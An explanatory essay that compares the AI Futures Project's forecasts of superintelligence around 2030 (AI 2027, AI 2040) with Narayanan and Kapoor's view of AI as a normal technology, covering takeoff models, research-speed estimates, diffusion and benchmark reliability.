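# Superintelligence by 2030 or 2040, or normal technology: two views of AI progress and the evidence for each

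## What the disagreement is about

Forecasters hold two sharply different views of the future of artificial intelligence (AI). On one view, AI systems will overtake human experts at nearly all mental work around 2030 unless governments delay them, and the world will change beyond recognition soon afterwards. On the other, AI will matter about as much as electricity did and spread about as slowly, over decades, with people and institutions in control throughout. Three texts set out these views at length, two of them from the same group.

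### The three texts

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the first text, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It illustrates how this might happen with a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its own AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He wrote *AI 2027* with the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They gave the story two endings, one in which the companies and countries race on and one in which they slow down. They recommended neither ending and said their aim was to predict accurately.

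Two weeks later, by coincidence, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published *AI as Normal Technology* in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, and with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its large effects on the economy and society will take decades to arrive. They meant the title phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prescription matters because they accept that human choices could still bring about a very different future, even one like *AI 2027*.

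The AI Futures Project published the third text, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026) summarized its argument as saying that people cannot prevent superintelligent AI forever, but can slow it down until the world is ready. They would do this through a verified agreement between the United States and China. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo returned as authors, and the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum also lists Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander did not co-write it, but he introduced it to his readers as a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

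### What the years stand for

In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been its authors' modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. If she gives some weight to a long run of later years, her median falls after her mode. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by authors from both camps, reports that when *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for human-level general AI was 2028, and Larsen's and Lifland's were both 2031.

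In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, 2030 is the forecast for superintelligence and 2040 is the goal. The announcement says that superintelligence would have come in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, which is the default path. The 2040 date belongs to Plan A, the agreement the group recommends, and is how long they would like to hold superintelligence back. They think such an agreement is unlikely. The summary of an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) gives their probability for Plan A or something like it as 5–20%. It is therefore wrong to report that the group "now predicts superintelligence in 2040".

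The later date does not bring the group any closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. Change under Plan A is slow only compared with the alternative. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Governments need a treaty to hold progress even to that pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow without a treaty, because firms, professions and regulators take time to change how they work.

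Narayanan and Kapoor put no year on their own view. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025, and they declined to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. In a guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they explained that such scenarios make sense only to people who already hold the other view. This is a fair point about method, but a forecast of "decades" is harder to prove wrong than one with a date. The nearest they come to a number is in the joint statement, where they expect humans to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

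### The terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A system that could argue cases better than the best barristers, design chips better than the best engineers and run a laboratory better than any living biologist would be getting close. Kokotajlo and his co-authors use a slightly stricter definition in *AI 2027*, where the system has to be "much better" than the best human at every such task.

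Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea of superintelligence is incoherent as people usually conceive it, partly because human ability is not fixed. They argue that people owe their abilities less to biology than to mastery of tools, including AI, so an advance in AI often also raises the performance of the human experts it is compared with.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no agreed meaning, which causes much confusion. The joint statement in Asterisk uses the term "strong AGI" for "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything humans can do, only faster and cheaper. Such a system could work as a remote colleague who takes on any project in the firm, picks up the firm's habits in the first month and needs no more supervision than a senior employee. Strong AGI matches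 the best people and superintelligence surpasses them, but writers often use the terms interchangeably.

A *normal technology* may transform society, but it does so gradually, as people and institutions adopt it and stay in control of it. Electricity is the standard example. Such a technology can still be disruptive and dangerous. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) writes that it could bring financial bubbles, monopolies on the scale of Standard Oil, the decline of whole occupations, and a dangerous early period like that of coal mining before it was adequately regulated. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point to AI companions and to delusions that chatbots have fed in some users as effects that surprised most observers.

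*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms, professions and public bodies after someone has invented it and turned it into products. It differs from availability, because people can have access to a technology and rarely use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its hundreds of millions of users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide in AI as Normal Technology. Some barriers to use can fall quickly, though. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically.

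A model's *time horizon* measures its capability by the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a time horizon of two hours at 50% succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may need only minutes for these tasks, and it may still fail at some tasks that a person would finish in five minutes.

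*Hard power* is the ability to compel others by force or by withholding what they need. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd and dockworkers who close a port both have it. It matters to the debate because rulers have always depended on such people, and might depend on them less if machines could do the same work.

### Where the two camps do not differ

Both sides think AI is important. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to electricity, and they think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as industrial machines took over most physical ones. They also don't think progress has stalled. Many people found GPT-5 disappointing, and some warmed to the essay for that reason. In a guide published soon after GPT-5 came out, Narayanan and Kapoor told those readers that they had probably misunderstood the essay. They predict that AI's effects will come slowly even if capabilities keep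 advancing quickly, so they wrote that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not count against their view.

The forecasters do not oppose AI. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor when *AI 2040* came out. He also sounds much like his opponents when he talks about existing systems. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that if development froze today, society would still go through a change on the scale of the internet over about 20 years. He expects AI that can take over AI research to break this pattern.

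### Three questions that often pass for one

People who ask whether AI progress is "fast" may be asking how capable AI systems will become and by when, how soon those capabilities will change the economy, or who will hold power after that change. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, as the practice of law shows.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. AI capability does seem to be advancing fast. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can learn very little from this score about whether AI can practise law. The exam emphasises subject knowledge, where language models are strong, and gives little weight to skills that are hard to measure in a standardised test on a computer.

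Suppose, though, that later models acquire those skills too. A law firm's client pays to win her case or settle it on good terms, not for the briefs themselves. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, point out that the opposing firm will have the same model. Each firm can then file more and better motions, so each has to, and much of the advantage cancels out. A human judge still has to read everything at human speed. If the client uses a chatbot instead of a firm, the chatbot's provider faces state laws against the unauthorised practice of law, which carry fines and sometimes criminal penalties. How these laws apply to AI is still unclear, and that alone may deter some providers.

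Curl and colleagues' historical precedent is discovery, the stage before trial at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search should have made this cheaper, but digital records also multiplied, and lawyers learned to demand too much from their opponents or overwhelm them with documents. One association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence on discovery is limited and that they cannot say how far digitisation drove its costs, so the parallel is only suggestive. None of the obstacles they describe depends on the model being a poor lawyer, so a person can consistently answer "fast" to the question about capability and "slow" to the one about the economy.

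The forecasters reply by pointing to the AI companies themselves, which Kokotajlo complains are automating their own jobs first when they ought to leave them until last. Research inside these companies faces no opposing counsel or licensing statute. If it speeds up enough, very capable systems could exist before the legal profession has changed its rules, and slow diffusion elsewhere would be weak evidence of what those systems, or the people who command them, could do.

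An answer to the question about the economy does not settle the question of power. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers does not need to wait for an industry to reorganise itself. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, explaining that their case about jobs depends on how fast AI diffuses, while their case about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They were answering Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but rejects their account of the dangers. *AI 2040* describes the reverse case, in which nearly everyone has lost their job by the late 2030s, but many companies in several countries own comparable AI systems and no single company can dominate the rest.

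The questions are distinct, but the two camps do not give them equal weight. For Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the answer about capability largely determines the answers to the other two, and all three depend on whether AI can improve its own successors. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed that possibility in their original essay. They believe that what AI can do in the world is limited mostly by factors outside the system, which no improvement to its design can remove. They add, in a footnote to their guide, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does come to improve itself.

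The two sides disagree on five points. They differ on whether AI research done by AI will accelerate itself, and on whether a more capable system thereby gains more power over people and events. They expect employers to automate work at very different speeds. They also disagree about whether ordinary people would keep any hard power once machines could fight and work in their place, and whether control over AI will end up with a few companies, governments or individuals.

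## The case for superintelligence around 2030

The forecasters who expect superintelligence around 2030 think AI will master AI research well before other jobs. They expect AI systems to learn to write software first. Once these systems can do all the coding at an AI company, the company's research would speed up, and it would soon build systems that can also decide which research is worth doing. The company could then make progress without human researchers, with each generation of AI building a better one. Systems that far exceed people at AI research would then overtake the top human experts in other fields and go on to reach superintelligence.

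In the *AI 2027* scenario, this sequence takes nine months. OpenBrain has superhuman coders in March 2027. By the middle of the year, its AI agents do most of its research, which moves ten times as fast as it would without them. The agents then create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and superintelligence follows in December.

### Why AI research would come first

Suppose a company's researchers suspect that a model will reason better if it sees its training material in a different order. They have to decide that this idea deserves a week on the company's chips ahead of twenty others, then write the code and run the experiment. Afterward, they have to work out whether any improvement is real and what to try next. Forecasters call the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them *research taste*.

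In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect AI to master coding before research taste, the ability to judge which research directions are promising. A company can give a model millions of coding problems and check the answers automatically, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. They also expect AI research to be automated before most other professions, because AI companies have a strong incentive to automate it and plenty of data about how it is done, and the work requires no physical labor.

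AI would keep improving for a while even if it contributed nothing to its own development. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year. If the trends hold to the end of the decade, effective compute will grow a thousandfold. How much more capable that would make AI is uncertain, because each further gain in capability may take a much larger increase in compute.

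An intelligence explosion would come mainly from better algorithms, because a company can use them in its next training run but has to wait for factories to make better chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore asked how much AI could improve through better software alone, without any increase in the company's computing power for training.

### The milestones and their dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, which on 30 December 2025 replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, sets out five milestones on the path to superintelligence.

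| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the company's best researcher in taste and do all the coding, so that the company needs no human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best human researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median researcher at the company |
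| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best human by twice as much as the best exceeds the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives practical tests for some of these milestones. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A top-expert-dominating AI could take over 95% of American remote jobs, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, though it might not have the computing power to do them all at once.

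In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028. Lifland brought his median forward from mid-2032 by a similar amount, which would put it near the start of 2031. In its next update, published after *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

Kokotajlo's median for the next milestone, the full automation of AI research, is the end of 2028, according to the interview that Rodriguez and Cox recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026. That is only about half a year after his April median for the automated coder. If superintelligence then arrives in 2030, as on the default path of *AI 2040*, the rest of the takeoff would take a year or two. The group's headline date is therefore closer to Kokotajlo's forecast than to Lifland's.

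The ranges around these medians are very wide. In December 2025 Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that there would still be no artificial general intelligence in 2050.

### How AI 2027 calculated the takeoff

Kokotajlo and Lifland originally estimated how many years human researchers would need for each step between milestones, with no help from AI and no additional chips. They then divided by the speed-up that AI would provide. A speed-up of 25 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would have in 25 weeks without AI.

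| Step | Years for humans alone (median) | Speed-up from AI, start to end of step | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

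The original milestones were more demanding than later ones with the same names. The superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher both had to work 30 times as fast as the best human, with 30 times as many copies running as the company had researchers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the middle step, from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one, would take 19 years of research at the 2025 pace. They assumed that it would take ten years to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and another five to build the superhuman one, so the total stock of research would grow by half, from 10 years to 15. They defined the superintelligent AI researcher as twice as big a jump, so the stock would have to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34.

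The speed-up of 25 at the start of the step came from a thought experiment in which digital copies replace all the company's staff and work 30 times as fast. The copies still share the same chips, so each has only a thirtieth of the computing power for every hour of its own working time. Informal polls of researchers suggested that such a shortage would cut their pace to about 22% of what it would otherwise be, which leaves a speed-up of about 7. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making every copy as good as the best researcher, then roughly halved it because near-identical copies would share the same blind spots, which gave 26.

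Nineteen years of human research would take nine months at a constant speed-up of 25, or four weeks at 250. The speed-up rises from 25 to 250 during the step as the systems improve, so the whole step takes about 0.3 years, or less than four months.

The division is sound, but its inputs are mostly guesses. One of the polls reached six AI safety researchers, and another reached eight of the forecasters' friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A different method put the speed-up from superhuman AI researchers at 417, but the forecasters set that figure aside because it felt too high. The human-only estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. If the superhuman researcher took ten more years of human work instead of five, the 19 years would become 60, and the step would last about eleven months at the same speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% range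 of two weeks to 56 years for the step, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

### The growth law behind the forecast

Whether AI research accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips. But the easy improvements come first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last. Economists describe research in general with a formula that includes both effects. The researcher Tom Davidson applied it to AI, and Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on his work.

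Let A be the level of the software, meaning how much useful work a given set of chips can do with it. Let R be the amount of research effort. In each period A grows by a percentage proportional to

A^(−β) · R^λ

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time the software's quality doubles, the same research effort improves it half as fast. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for the same chips.

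When humans do the research, R depends on hiring, which cannot keep up with a rapidly rising A. When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so if λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. When r is less than 1, progress slows down.

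Suppose the hardware is fixed, β is 1 and the software takes six months to double for the first time. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, so the second takes about four and a half months and the third about three and a half. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, even an endless series of doublings would take only about 25 months in total. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, so progress continues but keeps slowing.

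Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. They take 23 months if r is 1.4, five years if r is exactly 1, and 15 years if r is 0.7. A modest disagreement about r can therefore lead one person to expect an intelligence explosion and another to expect a long period of steady improvement.

The pace depends on the exponents themselves as well as on their ratio. The AI Futures Project's formula for the same quantity sets λ at 1 and lets β vary. With an r of 1.4, each doubling then takes 0.82 times as long as the last, and the total rises to about 33 months. Progress still accelerates whenever r is above 1.

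No real process could follow the accelerating curve to its end. In the example with r at 1.4, the twentieth doubling would take less than a day, which is too short to train a large model, let alone test it and learn from the result. A fixed set of chips can also perform only so many operations per second, which limits what even a perfect program could do. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions normally slow this kind of growth long before it becomes infinite, bending it into an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows when that would happen to AI research.

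Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that r must fall as software approaches its limits, but they think the limits are far away. They reject the default cap of 10,000 times today's efficiency in GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI. Davidson's default cap was a trillion times. If r stayed at 1.4 right up to the cap, the choice between these numbers would hardly affect timing, though it would greatly affect how capable the final system was. Software would reach 10,000 times its starting level after about 24 months, and it would reach a trillion times its starting level less than a month after that.

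### What the later model changed

With Lifland's median settings, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model puts the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 date from its older model. About two years of the delay came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The older model had assumed that progress did not get harder as the easy ideas ran out, and a bug in it exaggerated the help from early systems. Three other changes added a year each: slower expected growth in the company's chips and staff, counting the computing power that experiments use, and revised estimates, mostly about coding trends. The group attributes more of its change of mind to these corrections than to new evidence about AI.

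The new model also treats the takeoff differently from *AI 2027*, which used overall speed-ups. It tracks research taste separately and tests whether improvements in taste alone could make AI research accelerate. This is a stricter test than whether a takeoff would be fast, because it leaves out new chips and further gains in coding, both of which would help in practice.

In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the one before, which is close to the r = 0.7 example. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. But the doublings do get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they get faster at least as quickly as they did in *AI 2027*. The group attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste. It based that estimate on how quickly past systems went from weak human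 performance to the best human performance at various tasks.

Lifland expects a somewhat faster takeoff than his model predicts. The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year and a 43% chance that it follows within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, and because a company with a vast supply of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer chips. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment. So neither relies on software improving itself without limit, but both still think a takeoff of a few years or less is quite likely. The model supports that conclusion less strongly than *AI 2027* did, and the conclusion now rests more on their judgement.

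### The reply to the slow view

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answered Narayanan and Kapoor's essay point by point. The project's forecasters expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and then be able to do many things that now seem impossible. They therefore doubted that studying current systems can reveal the limits of future AI.

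One dispute is over why self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers could not let cars make millions of mistakes on public roads, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar limit wherever errors have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It attributes the delay to how much experience today's AI needs to learn something, and says future AI may need much less.

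One reader, who had taught adults to ride motorcycles, objected in the comments that people may learn so quickly because millions of years of evolution have given them balance and steering reflexes that an AI lacks. This is a reasonable objection. We know from human drivers that it is possible to learn with little practice, but we can't infer from them how soon engineers will build a system that does.

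In December 2025 Kokotajlo named two limitations of current AI that seemed to him especially plausible barriers to progress: its need for large amounts of data and its inability to keep learning on the job. In the July interview he still considered the need for data the most likely barrier. But he thinks it matters less in AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data, so AI could automate the research first and then discover how to learn from less. He also argues that people who predicted deep learning was about to hit a wall have a poor record, because AI overcame every barrier they named within a couple of years.

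The two sides also disagree about whether people are already near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance plays such a large part in the outcome. The AI Futures Project accepts that chance sets a limit, but sees no reason to think humans have reached it. It argues that a sceptic in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. Since then, researchers have found amateurs who forecast better, put them into teams that do better still, and built software that combines their predictions. The group concedes in a footnote that current forecasters may be at the limit. Its argument shows that we don't know where the limit is, but not that forecasts could become much better.

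In their reply, the forecasters also think AI could become so much more capable than people that disputes over how to define intelligence would stop mattering. They point out that Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and that anyone predicting what the two might do would need to know this, even if it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein.

The reply to the argument about slow diffusion is that the boldest users will set the pace, and hospitals and courts are among the most cautious. The actors who matter most in *AI 2027* are the government, the military and the AI companies, and the companies' own research faces few of the barriers that slow other professions. The forecasters add that a company with superintelligence could use it to remove obstacles elsewhere, such as by persuading officials to cut red tape. This last point assumes that superintelligence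 already exists, so it isn't evidence that superintelligence is coming.

Narayanan and Kapoor noted that AI development already relies heavily on AI. They expected its role to keep growing gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there would be no such moment, but its forecast curves, though smooth, become very steep. Narayanan and Kapoor also worried that AI researchers tend to crowd around fashionable ideas and neglect better ones. The AI Futures Project accepts this as a possible risk but doesn't estimate how much it would slow progress.

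### The premises that carry the most weight

The date depends above all on when the automated coder arrives. The original AI Futures Model predicted this by extending the trend in time horizons on software tasks. The prediction therefore depends on how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo has written that he does not know whether completing month-long tasks 80% of the time would be enough, or whether the system would have to manage hundred-year tasks. The prediction also depends on whether each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. Kokotajlo thinks it eventually must, since a system that beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

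METR, the nonprofit research group that measures time horizons, published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* in 2026. The note found that changing this one assumption could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It argues that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the matter, and that direct measurements of how much AI speeds up work would give a narrower range. Its own simpler model, which does not try to predict the takeoff, has AI doing 99% of AI research in about 2032. Someone who rejects Kokotajlo's date on these grounds may therefore still arrive at a date only a few years later.

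The speed of the takeoff depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. A common objection to a fast takeoff uses a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work in AI research cannot go any faster, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also choose better experiments. Even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it, research would move at least five times as fast if each experiment AI picked were worth five of the old ones. This is a good answer provided that AI can become much better than people at picking experiments.

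The evidence that AI's research taste can far exceed that of the best humans is weak. Kokotajlo and Lifland polled eight friends, who thought a company would progress about three times as fast if all its researchers had the best taste rather than median taste. From this and the salaries of top researchers, they inferred that the best humans are far below the maximum, and guessed that AI could exceed them a thousandfold or more. They compared themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. If the maximum is close to the best human researchers, AI would still speed up research a good deal, but the speed-up would level off as experiments had to wait for chips.

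Kokotajlo says he doesn't trust the model that much on the date of the automated coder, and he trusts it even less on the takeoff. He also expected 2026 to bring little evidence on takeoff speeds, because the main dispute is about how to model them. So even if the trends he cites make an early automated coder more likely, they are weak evidence about what would happen next.

Finally, superintelligence has to be better than people at everything, but the calculations are mostly about AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that an AI extremely good at research could easily acquire most other cognitive skills, and they added half a step to allow for that. The later model also converts research ability into general ability, and the AI Futures Project calls this conversion very rough. If the skills carry over less well than these forecasts assume, an AI company could automate its own research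 around 2028 and still have to train its AI in medicine, law and diplomacy one field at a time, partly on data that only hospitals, courts and governments can provide.

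## The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they think AI can change hospitals, courts and offices only as fast as people build products around it, learn to use them and reorganise their work, and that better models do little to speed this up.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will remain a tool. It presents this as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. It also argues that people can keep AI under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

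### Four stages and what slows them

Economists who study technologies such as electricity distinguish invention (discovering a principle) and innovation (making products that use it) from diffusion. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, Narayanan pointed out that people use electricity only through appliances, which somebody first had to invent. He and Kapoor split diffusion into early adoption, when individuals try out the products, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Narayanan illustrates the stages with software in slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

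| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas, and some lessons come only from use |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the tool helps its users | A capability is hard to turn into something reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals who create simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
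| Adaptation | Software made to fit each person or team | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about crowding comes partly from research on science in general. Their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* cites evidence that as the number of papers grows, scientists' attention concentrates on papers that are already widely cited, and new ideas have more trouble getting noticed. AI makes papers easier to produce, so it could make this worse.

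A common explanation for slowing progress is that the easy discoveries come first, an effect measured by the exponent β in the growth law behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor think this explains only part of the slowdown, and only within individual fields, because new tools keep opening up new fields. They take more seriously the possibility that additional research effort interferes with existing work, which would lower λ. If so, a company that used AI to multiply its researchers would gain less than it hoped. But AI systems doing research could read far more papers than people can, so they might avoid this problem.

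Early adopters of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software with little help) also had a lot to learn. Narayanan says they mostly tried "vibe coding" at first, in which the user describes what she wants and largely trusts the result. They later found that this worked poorly for building software for customers and developed more careful methods.

Narayanan expects adaptation to take decades, and he thinks it has not really begun even in software. He speculates that if agents could write very large programs without filling them with bugs, it might no longer make sense for billions of people to share one program. Each team could have its own, and companies might write their software themselves instead of buying it. He argues that nobody yet knows what the industry should turn into, and that finding out takes time.

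### The electrification of factories

Before electricity, a single large steam engine drove a whole factory through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing steam with electric power without changing anything else, and the results disappointed them. Narayanan compares this with the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. The large gains came when owners realised that electricity could carry power to wherever a machine needed it, so they could arrange the factory around the order of the work, as on an assembly line. Narayanan says this took 40 years, partly because firms also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers, and governments had to write new labour laws.

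Devine (1983) reports that steam engines still provided about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery around 1900, some 16 years after a factory first used an electric motor. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and electric motors provided about 78% of the capacity in 1929. Electricity's low share in 1900 was a poor guide to its share 20 years later, so low use of AI today is compatible with rapid change later. Devine also calls the shift to electricity perhaps the most rapid and complete of all transitions in energy use, so other such transitions may have taken even longer.

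Economists have used this history before. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) considered why measured productivity was growing so slowly just as microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology arrived. His title compares the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator.

The analogy is imperfect because a factory owner had to rearrange a building full of heavy machines, while an office can install new software in an afternoon. That part of the delay may be shorter for AI. But training, hiring practices and laws also had to change, and it is not clear that these change faster now than they did in 1900.

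Some critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies. In 2026 the blogger oliviahelens argued in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and very little evidence about the technology itself. On this view, earlier technologies helped people act on their thoughts, whereas AI does some of the thinking, so its effects could be unprecedented even if they arrive gradually. An interviewer for Persuasion (2026) raised a milder objection with Narayanan, saying that something on the scale of electricity seemed pretty abnormal even if it took decades. Narayanan replied that individuals, businesses and policymakers should all take AI seriously. Part of this dispute is about the word "normal", since he and Kapoor have always said that a normal technology can transform society. The rest is about whether a machine that can reason would spread in the same way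 as one that can't, and the history of electric motors provides no evidence on that question.

### Why high scores can mislead

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for testing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks measure progress in methods well, but in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they complain that people mistake the scores for progress in applications. They blame this confusion for much of the hype about imminent economic change. They usually cite the bar exam as a test that leaves out most of a lawyer's job. Even a test made up entirely of realistic tasks can mislead if it reports only how many the system got right.

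Suppose an AI agent processes 70% of a firm's invoices correctly. If it always succeeds with typed invoices and always fails with handwritten ones, the firm can give it the typed ones without checking its work. If it fails unpredictably on 30% of all invoices, somebody has to check every one, and the firm may save very little. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases.

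The team therefore measured reliability separately. It tested whether agents gave consistent results, whether they coped with small changes in their surroundings, whether they could tell when they had failed, and how much damage their failures did. In models released over about two years by three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The slow improvement helps explain why firms have been slow to let AI work alone. It is weaker evidence about the next decade, because developers had mostly worked on accuracy, and Narayanan hopes that reliability will keep improving.

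He thinks an agent can, for now, have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. A coding assistant can be general-purpose and work on important software if a programmer watches it. A fraud detector can work without supervision because it does only one thing.

Public demonstrations need similar care. In May 2026 Google said its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, that Google had not clearly defined what counted as human help, and that it had not released the code. Without the code, outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied parts of the system from the internet, where students' operating systems are easy to find. The five researchers still accepted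 the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. They want independent researchers to run more such tests on long, messy tasks.

### Caution, and what only use can teach

People adopt AI most slowly where a mistake could injure someone or take away their freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals would do, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime or a parent would mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, since nobody can foresee everything a complex model might do once it is in use.

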